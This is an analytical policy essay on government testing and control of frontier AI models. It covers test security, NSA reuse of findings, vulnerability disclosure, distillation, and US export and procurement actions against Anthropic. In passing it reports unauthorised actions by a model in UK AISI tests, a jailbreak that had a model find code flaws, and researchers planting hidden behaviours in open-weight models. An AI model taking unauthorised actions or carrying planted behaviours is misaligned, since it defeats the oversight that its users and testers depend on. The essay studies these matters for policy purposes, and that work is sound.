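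A developer that runs the test on its own servers can detect a large distillation effort, because the tester would send many more prompts than the test needs. But it cannot detect whether an agency that ran an honest test later trains a model on the transcripts, so only a rule or a contract can prevent that.

### Where should the test take place?

RAND's report defines five security levels according to the attackers that a system could probably withstand:

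- SL1 withstands amateurs.
- SL2 withstands professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easiest.
- SL3 withstands criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
- SL4 withstands most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups.
- SL5 could plausibly withstand most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND did not rate arrangements for government testing, so the last column of this table is an estimate based on its definitions.

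| Where the model runs | Who controls the machines | What the tester could take | Outside attackers it could withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The developer | Replies and discoveries | Criminals, if the developer reaches SL3 |
| Government enclave | The government, with technical locks on the weights | Replies and discoveries, plus the weights if the locks fail | Many state hackers, if the enclave reaches SL4 |
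| Classified network | The government | Everything | Most state hackers, but probably not every SL5 operation |

Testing on the developer's servers is safest for the developer because it creates no new copy of the model. RAND lists both extra, less secure copies and access the developer has approved among the ways thieves reach weights. The developer also keeps a record of every prompt. But the servers are usually connected to the internet, and RAND thought in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect such a system from a determined and capable state. Secret test questions would also pass through a private company's computers.

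In a government enclave, the developer would load encrypted weights onto a sealed system, and the chips would decrypt them only during computation. Current chips do not fully support this. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that chipmakers' commercial security designs assume that nobody attacks the hardware physically. An agency that houses the machines is in the best position to mount such an attack. The enclave could therefore protect the weights from foreign hackers but would protect them much less from the agency itself.

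A classified network has no connection to the public internet, and its users have security clearances. RAND's benchmark for SL5 requires protection as strong as that given to the most sensitive American secrets, so a top-secret network would meet part of it. The benchmark also requires eight independent layers of security, which a classified network does not necessarily have. American intelligence agencies have also suffered severe breaches.

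A developer whose model runs on a classified network usually cannot see what the agency does with it. RAND's security levels don't address this well, because RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

The draft SL5 standard, which a cross-industry task force published in March 2026, updates RAND's top security level. It assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Hardware would limit the data leaving each enclave, and staff would have to move anything larger on encrypted disks.

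The task force wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. But Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. A developer that wants the best protection against foreign states may therefore have to depend more on its own government.

Most tests seem best run on the developer's servers. If the questions are too secret for that, the developer could bring a machine to the agency's premises and keep its own staff beside it throughout the test. Neither side would want the other to keep the machine's disks afterwards, so both could watch them being destroyed.

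### The agency that tests hacking also hacks

The NSA would be the most capable American tester of a model's hacking ability, but it also has the most use for what a test might find. Part of its job is breaking into foreign networks, and a model like Mythos can greatly reduce the time hackers need to launch an attack (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Defense One reported that current and former officials told The New York Times the NSA was already using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks. It was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The agency wants AI for its intelligence work too. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports that David Imbordino, who heads the agency's cybersecurity directorate, said AI could help analysts triage far more data and compare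 separate pieces of information much faster.

Using Mythos this way is not extraction if Anthropic agreed to it, and the NSA reportedly has special arrangements with the company. But an agency that is both examiner and customer has mixed motives. Kosiba said that the NSA wanted access to all the models, which could have meant using a company's service, running a model inside a government system or testing the security of classified networks. An agreement that doesn't separate these purposes would let the agency use a copy made for testing in its operations.

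The agency also has a practical reason to want its own copies. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the administration's export-control dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon has separately fought Anthropic over the company's limits on military uses. An agency with its own copy of the weights would not have to worry about losing access or about the company's limits.

President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, issued three days after the June order, pushes agencies further in this direction. It tells them to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. The service also says the order's review window should give agencies time to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. This is not evidence of misuse, because an examiner has to study offensive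 uses to understand the danger, but the same work would show the NSA's own hackers how they could use the model.

Kosiba promised that people would always check that the NSA's use of AI complied with the law. He mainly meant surveillance laws, which protect people the agency might spy on but do little for developers or users of flawed software.

The NSA also has a duty to defend American networks, and it sometimes discloses software flaws it could have exploited. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious weakness in how Windows checked digital certificates, and Microsoft fixed it. Excluding the agency from testing entirely would waste its expertise. It would be safer for the NSA to help design the tests while another agency runs them and receives the results.

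### Which flaws would the government reveal?

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal newly discovered flaws. The White House published the rules in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, and other agencies normally have five business days to say whether they have an interest. A board representing ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA, weighs the flaw's value for spying against the harm if someone else finds it. The rules favour disclosure and require the board to reconsider every year any flaw it keeps secret.

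Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has said the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept. Under the rules, agreements with private companies may restrict what officials can disclose. A testing agreement with broad secrecy terms could therefore prevent officials from warning the maker of the flawed software.

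The EternalBlue hacking tool shows what can go wrong when a state keeps a software flaw secret. The NSA reportedly used the tool for more than five years before it told Microsoft about the flaw in 2017. Outsiders published the tool soon afterwards. The WannaCry attackers then used it against organisations that had not installed Microsoft's fix, infecting 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

The usual argument for keeping a flaw secret is that nobody else is likely to find it soon. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 secret flaws and ways to exploit them, and estimated that outsiders would independently discover about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. Other researchers put the figure higher, but even at 20%, an agency would still have most of its secrets after a year.

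That argument is much weaker for flaws that a model finds shortly before its release, because customers will soon be able to use the same model. If the model finds a particular flaw in 2% of attempts and 100 users each try once, there is an 87% chance that at least one will find it (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87). An agency that kept the flaw secret might have only a few weeks to exploit it before criminals could do the same.

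The government should therefore disclose almost everything a model finds in software Americans use. The case for secrecy is stronger if only a hostile military uses the software, or if the developer never plans to release the model.

Where the test runs also affects who learns of a software flaw found during it. If the test runs on the developer's servers, the developer can see the flaw in its own records and warn the software's maker, but if it runs on a classified network, the agency may be the only one that knows.

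Other governments divide these jobs differently. Britain's main tester of frontier models, UK AISI, belongs to a civilian department, so it is separate from GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, which has its own process for deciding which flaws to reveal. In China, companies that sell network products must report any flaw in those products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. The rule helps officials coordinate repairs, but it also gives the state early knowledge of flaws that its hackers could use, whether or not a model found them.

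### Does any rule bar the reuse of test results?

No published American rule appears to stop an agency from using the results of a model test in its own hacking operations. The June order leaves such terms to later negotiation, and the Trade Secrets Act covers leaks but not an agency's internal use of what it learns. A developer might win compensation afterwards, but that would not protect a hospital whose software still had a flaw found in the test. The EU sets tighter limits on what officials may request and keep.

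American law on federal statistics offers a good precedent. When a federal statistical agency collects information under a promise of confidentiality, it may use that information only for statistical purposes, and an official who wilfully discloses it can face up to five years in prison. Congress could likewise allow agencies to use test transcripts only to assess a model, improve its safeguards and repair flaws found in testing.

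Such a rule would need an exception for emergencies, such as evidence of an attack already under way. It should also cover models trained on the transcripts. Otherwise an agency could delete the transcripts and keep a model that had learned the abilities recorded in them.

Developers can ask for these terms in a testing agreement without waiting for Congress. They can also ask for a deadline for reporting flaws and a list of everyone who receives the results. Because the American scheme is voluntary, a large developer has the bargaining power to get at least some of this.

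### Has any examiner extracted a model?

There is no public evidence that a government examiner has copied a model's weights without the developer's consent, distilled a model from test results or used a flaw found during a test in a hacking operation. This applies to the NSA and to the civilian testing institutes in the United States and Britain.

How reassuring the lack of evidence is depends on the type of access. If the model stayed on the developer's servers, the developer would probably have noticed an attempt to copy the weights. The lack of evidence is much less reassuring about distillation from ordinary test records, because the developer never sees what happens to them afterwards. It is least reassuring about tests on classified networks, where the people who knew about an extraction could break the law by revealing it.

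The strongest argument for limits is therefore that the access, the motive and the lack of clear rules already exist. Companies require two signatures on a cheque even if no accountant has stolen from them. But a ban on all government testing would prevent a kind of theft that nobody has shown to have happened, and it would also end tests that have already found weaknesses in developers' safeguards.

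### The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported

There is much more evidence of extraction by foreign companies. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

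These totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic could recognise the campaigns only by linking many accounts through their internet addresses, technical details and similar prompts. Anthropic says the campaigns focused on Claude's strongest skills, such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

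The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek were less than 1% of the total. If well chosen, they could have helped it improve particular skills, but they could not account for most of what its models can do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying its rivals as copyists, and outsiders can't check its attribution without the underlying records. Still, it published specific counts and named the companies, which makes its claim easier to challenge than a general complaint about China.

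OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee the same month. In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese government rejected the accusation.

The Chinese state's involvement is much less certain than the campaigns themselves. Anthropic accused companies and published no evidence that officials had directed them. It did report that DeepSeek had used Claude to produce censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions. That could be a sign of state involvement, but DeepSeek would need such answers anyway to pass China's tests of chatbots.

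### The recording device at OpenAI

A thief can also learn a developer's secrets without access to its models. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty.

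The criminal complaint alleges that Alfozan asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms, calendars and the locations of executives' meetings, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. It also alleges that security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left unattended. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its own models to help trace the first device. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

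Recordings of meetings could still be valuable. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's five levels to research know-how and point out that a brief conversation can convey some of it, which a cap of 10 gigabytes a day can't prevent. They recommend limiting each person to the parts of the research they need to know. That would also be a sensible rule for government examiners who visit a developer's offices.

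In a later filing, on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Many of these involved possible trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. He also appeared to have uploaded some recordings to an online storage service. CBS News reported that the device behind the television had been there for only about two days, so most of the September recordings presumably came from somewhere else.

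The evidence of a foreign sponsor has not grown in the same way. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government. *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reports that one of them was a member of the royal family who was trying to recruit him for a Saudi AI project. The Saudi consulate also offered to pay his bond. All of this could fit espionage, but also a job search and a government helping its citizen. His lawyer says Alfozan has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

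Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as an example of how far people will go to overtake American AI, but he did not say that a state had sponsored it, according to Asianet Newsable. In mid-November, prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for another country, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later, one of the prosecutors told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on the engineer's computer.

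Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

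## How governments move from examining models to controlling their release

Critics of government testing predict that officials who examine models will end up controlling them. In 2026 the US government tried four times to decide who could use an American company's model, or for what. Two attempts followed discoveries about a model's ability to hack, but neither discovery seems to have come from the government's own pre-release tests. A third began with a contract dispute, and too little is public about the fourth to be sure how it began.

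### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which had always been in place. By January 2026 its policy for military users allowed some offensive hacking and foreign intelligence work.

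The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives the undisputed facts of what followed. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's leaders, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that Claude is both a danger to the armed forces and something they can't do without.

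Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. He made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, section 3252 of the military code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

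None of this followed from a test. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had identified no supply chain risk from the company before 2 March. Its only justification was a four-page memo, which relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the military was using it. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic couldn't enforce its two restrictions technically, because they existed only in the contract and the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

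Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that they were irrelevant under this statute.

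Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that is open about its restrictions and enforces them honestly does not pose the kind of risk the statute covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She has a good point, because the majority's reasoning could cover almost any AI company. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates. Every developer that sells to the Pentagon trains its model, and most can update it.

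In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, arguing that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. The concern is reasonable, because a commander can't plan around software that might refuse an order. But it is a much stronger reason to buy a different model than to stop a contractor from using Claude for work it does well.

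The litigation continues. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision before finding reasons for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

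The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split vote and the conflict with the California ruling also make a rehearing more likely than usual.

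For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still buy it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He cited its terms of service, which he said ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

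### Who could use Mythos Preview?

The second episode began with Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills, which the company made public on 7 April. It shared the model with about 50 organisations so they could fix their software, and planned to add 70 more.

In late April or early May, the White House said it opposed the expansion. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that it was concerned about national security and about whether Anthropic would have enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. The first concern is understandable, since each new user is another point from which a dangerous model could leak or be misused. The second is a customer's worry about slower service and is unrelated to whether the model is dangerous.

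The White House does not seem to have cited any legal authority for its objection. In May, no law or order required Anthropic to ask before sharing the model. Trump had not yet signed the June order, which describes how the government and a developer might choose trusted partners together. The objection was therefore only a request, though it came from a government that had blacklisted Anthropic two months earlier.

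The White House's objection delayed the expansion by about a month at most. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) reports that the group grew to 150 organisations and that Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more in 15 countries. The company announced the wider access on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. It is unclear whether the White House had withdrawn its objection by then or Anthropic had decided to ignore it. The foreign organisations soon lost their access.

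### The export directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two successors to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 went to selected organisations, and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards against hacking requests, went on general sale. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

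Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its customers were American, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the model had found a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

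Anthropic has an interest in making the jailbreak sound trivial, and the government has not published its account. But if Anthropic's description is accurate, the suspension achieved little, because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have used GPT-5.5 to find the same flaws that evening. The government's best reply is that a small jailbreak found within three days of launch suggests that attackers with more time would find worse ones. That is plausible, but it applies to every model on the market. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that defeats such safeguards very broadly.

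Officials and Anthropic then negotiated. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of the main negotiators, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the letter.

### How can export law reach a model on a server?

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, sending controlled software or technical information abroad over the internet counts as an export. So does revealing controlled technical information to a foreigner inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The directive could therefore apply to a foreign engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco offices, because someone who works with the weights or the training code receives the technology itself.

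The legal argument is harder to apply to customers. A person in Paris who asks Fable 5 a question receives text, while the weights stay on the server. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet is a service, and that the service itself is not subject to the export regulations. A government lawyer could reply that some of the model's answers contain controlled technology, since the regulations already cover certain hacking tools. But that is a better argument for blocking those answers than for blocking the whole model, because most of its answers have nothing to do with hacking.

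Lutnick cited concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. The phrase comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the government identifies such technologies through a process that includes public comment. The Commerce Department can then impose interim controls by informing a company that it needs a licence. If Lutnick relied on this part of the Act, he would have had to show that the government had already identified models like Fable 5 in this way. It is unclear whether it had, or whether he relied on a different provision.

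No court has settled these questions. This was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, and Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. Legion, a legal technology company, sued because its Canadian staff had lost access to the models. But a customer is a less natural challenger than the developer, and the government lifted the controls within days of the lawsuit.

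The nationality rule is also a poor match for the stated danger. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, and a Canadian hospital that used the model to find flaws in its own systems would be no threat. The directive kept Americans from using the jailbreak only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. The rule makes more sense if, as Bloomberg suggested, officials also feared that foreigners would steal the model.

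### Why a letter avoids the debate a rule would bring

The Commerce Department often uses "is informed" letters, which tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular product. Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about exports to China. The directive to Anthropic had much the same effect.

A public rule on the export of AI models would have to define which models it covered, using a standard that applied to everyone. Once the department published the rule, other developers, foreign customers and allied governments could object that the definition was too broad. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual public comment requirements and from ordinary judicial review, but the department still invites comments on many of its rules. If the department sends a letter instead, it does not have to explain why Fable 5 is too dangerous for foreigners and GPT-5.5 is not.

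The company that receives the letter is also in a poor position to object. Each day of argument costs it revenue. In June, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. Its rivals had little reason to help, because they could gain its customers. RUSI warns that without a common standard, each developer will have to bargain with the government alone.

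Letters have real advantages over rules. A rule can take months to write, and a public explanation of the jailbreak would have taught people how to use it. A letter is also easy to withdraw, as this one was. Congress could keep these advantages by letting such letters take effect at once but expire after two weeks unless the department publishes its reasons, with any dangerous details removed. In Anthropic's case, officials would have had to publish their reasons by 26 June or let the letter expire.

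The next directive may be easier to issue. During the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it can collect customers' citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other AI companies to consider whether they also need controls based on nationality. A company that knows its customers' nationalities can cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. Officials would then face fewer complaints at home and might leave the restrictions in place longer.

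### The request about GPT-5.6

On 25 June, with Fable 5 still offline, Politico reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. According to HSF Kramer's summary of the reporting, officials wanted OpenAI to start with a small group of approved organisations while they evaluated security concerns. OpenAI gave the model to a restricted group for about two weeks. One version, GPT-5.6 Sol, later went on sale to the public.

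Officials gave no legal basis for the request and didn't need one if OpenAI agreed. The executive order had been in force for only three weeks, and the agencies were still designing the voluntary framework it called for, so there was no agreed threshold for GPT-5.6 to cross and no procedure for deciding which organisations to approve.

It is also unclear what the government had found. OpenAI has had a testing agreement with CAISI since 2024, so officials may well have examined GPT-5.6 before they made the request. Limiting the release to a small group of defenders for two weeks was a sensible, light restriction if officials had discovered a specific danger. But if they had found nothing and only wanted more time, OpenAI delayed a product because it was afraid to refuse.

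OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market with 90 minutes' notice. It had good reason to fear that a refusal might bring a similar letter, even if nobody in the administration said so.

### Did testing lead to control?

The government's defence is that it acted on specific security findings. This is most convincing for the June directive, because officials did have evidence of a jailbreak, though a minor one. However, the evidence doesn't seem to have come from the government's testing programme. The government had previewed Fable 5 before release and had spent weeks with Anthropic, UK AISI and private testers trying to break its safeguards, and the launch still went ahead. According to Forrest, news reports credited the discovery to a company using the models, as well as to the government. Officials could have received the same tip and sent the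 same letter even if they had never tested a model.

The Mythos Preview case is similar because Anthropic itself had published the alarming results. In the Pentagon dispute, there was no finding to act on. The GPT-5.6 request, the mildest of the four, is the only one that may have followed directly from an official test.

So these events are weak evidence that examination leads to control, but better evidence that the US government can control models without examining them, by using purchasing law, export law and its ability to make trouble for a company. Stopping CAISI's tests might have made the government use these powers more crudely, since officials who know less about a model are more likely to overreact to a demonstration they don't understand.

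Critics reply that the result is licensing without a statute. Bloomberg made this charge in June, noting that the executive order had disclaimed any licensing regime less than two weeks earlier. Strictly speaking, this was not licensing, because a licence is permission a company must get before it sells something, and Anthropic had already launched Fable 5 when the letter arrived. But a developer that expects officials to shut down models they dislike will ask for their approval first. OpenAI's staggered release looks like an early example. For the developer, the system then works like licensing, but without the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that a licensing law would normally include.

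Testing could become more important in such a system. A developer that needs informal approval will offer officials early access to get it, and the officials will then have more findings to cite when they want to delay a release. The threat of control may therefore lead to examination more often than examination leads to control, which is the reverse of what was predicted.

In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Anthropic and the government therefore disagree mainly about procedure, and Congress could settle much of that disagreement.

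### Who gets to test a model first?

The US government has also tried to control when allied governments can examine American models. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before its partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

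A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government replied publicly that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle these risks alone.

The effect was already visible. Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. If the American official described the policy correctly, US agencies had presumably tested Astra first.

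There is a reasonable security argument for letting US agencies test a model first. If it can break into American government networks, officials will want to repair those networks before anyone else can use it, and even a close ally's copy of the test results could leak. But this can leave the second tester too little time to do anything useful. If a developer finishes a model 30 days before launch and US agencies take 25 of them, UK AISI has five days, which is about as long as it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and enough to find only the obvious problems.

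On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed course and developers could once again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented. Because the original request was informal, the government did not have to publish or justify the reversal, and it could renew the request just as easily.

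UK AISI is vulnerable to this because it has no legal right to examine a model. It needs the developer's consent, and for several weeks it also needed the White House's. Its large budget and good reputation give developers reasons to cooperate, but they don't help when the developer's government objects. British testers can currently be surer of access to an open-weight Chinese model than to the best model from the United States, their closest ally.

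A British law requiring access would help only partly. The EU has such a law, which lets its AI Office demand access to models sold in Europe. But officials in London and Brussels are foreign nationals, so a directive worded like the one in June would cover them too. A developer that received both a European demand and an American ban would have to violate one of them or withdraw the model from Europe. The companies' staff and headquarters are in the United States, so most would probably obey the US government.

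An exception in American export law would better protect allied governments. The regulations already contain one for some exports to cooperating governments, and the Commerce Department could write a similar one for their testing institutes, with conditions on security and secrecy. Britain could offer its test results in return.

American officials have good reason to want those results. Seventeen of the 19 unauthorised actions in UK AISI's July tests involved Mythos 5, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. If the White House had kept Mythos 5 from British testers, it would have been less likely to learn how the model behaved on the live internet.

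## Secret state control over a model's behaviour

Anthropic's customers noticed the June directive at once, because their models stopped working. A government could also try to change a model secretly, so that it kept answering questions while serving the state. Britain, Australia, China and the United States all have laws that can force technology companies to help in secret. Lawmakers wrote these laws mainly for phones, messages and files, so some of them are hard to apply to AI models. Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in open-weight models, so this kind of change is technically possible on at least a modest scale. There is no public evidence that any state has secretly done this to a frontier model.

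### Britain and the Apple case

Under section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a communications company a technical capability notice. This orders the company to maintain the technical ability to carry out surveillance warrants, which can include removing its own encryption. A judicial commissioner, a senior judge who reviews surveillance, must approve the notice. Privacy International points out in *PI Apple TCN Challenge* that recipients are under gagging orders.

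The Home Office gave Apple a notice in January 2025, and the press soon found out. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* describes the notice's scope using "assumed facts", which let judges discuss it in public while the government refused to confirm it. On those facts, Apple had to be able to hand over data stored by iCloud users anywhere in the world, and to remove encryption where practicable. Officials would still have needed a warrant aimed at particular people, organisations or premises. In February 2025 Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain. This optional setting prevents even Apple from reading a customer's files. The company says it has never built a backdoor, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

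The American government objected. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*. But Britain then issued a revised notice covering only users in Britain, Singh reports in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's first case because of a "change in circumstances", according to the reporter Elizabeth Greenberg. Apple has since brought a new case.

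On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the Home Office had to confirm that it had given Apple a notice. The government had not shown that confirming it would damage national security, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. By then newspapers had been writing about the notice for 21 months. The notice still stands and its text is still secret. The tribunal is not expected to decide whether the notice is lawful until 2027.

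The Act's wording does not easily cover changing what an AI model says. Its definition of a telecommunications operator is broad enough that it might include a chatbot company, so a notice could probably require the company to keep the ability to hand over a suspect's chats. But making the model favour British foreign policy in everyone's chats would not help officials carry out a warrant. It is less clear whether the Act covers making the model draw information out of one suspect. Some British warrants authorise interference with equipment to obtain information, and a government lawyer could argue that this covers the servers that run the model.

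The Apple case may help settle this. Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists five arguments Apple makes, one of which is that the Act does not let the government dictate which security features a company offers. If the tribunal agrees, using a notice to dictate how a model behaves will be even harder.

Apple could challenge its notice because it was the recipient. Privacy International, the campaign group Liberty and two individuals also brought cases, but they could hardly have done so without the leak. The tribunal refused to let WhatsApp join the campaigners' case, according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*. People who used a secretly altered model would also need a leak before they could challenge the alteration.

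### What the other three laws could compel

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 comes closer to covering AI models. It applies to anyone who provides an electronic service with users in Australia. The kinds of help that officials can require include modifying the characteristics of a service and concealing covert actions. Each compulsory order must serve law enforcement or national security and be reasonable and proportionate. An agency could plausibly use the Act to make a chatbot treat one terrorism suspect differently from its other users.

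The Act's best-known safeguard forbids orders that would build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, such as encryption. This would stop an order to weaken the login system for every customer, but it might not stop an order to slant the model's answers, because an answer is not a form of electronic protection. The company would have to argue that the order was disproportionate or had nothing to do with crime or security, and it would probably win in most cases. It can ask a technical expert and a former judge to assess an order to build something new, and it can go to court. Users are unlikely to find out, because anyone who reveals an order without permission faces up to five years in prison.

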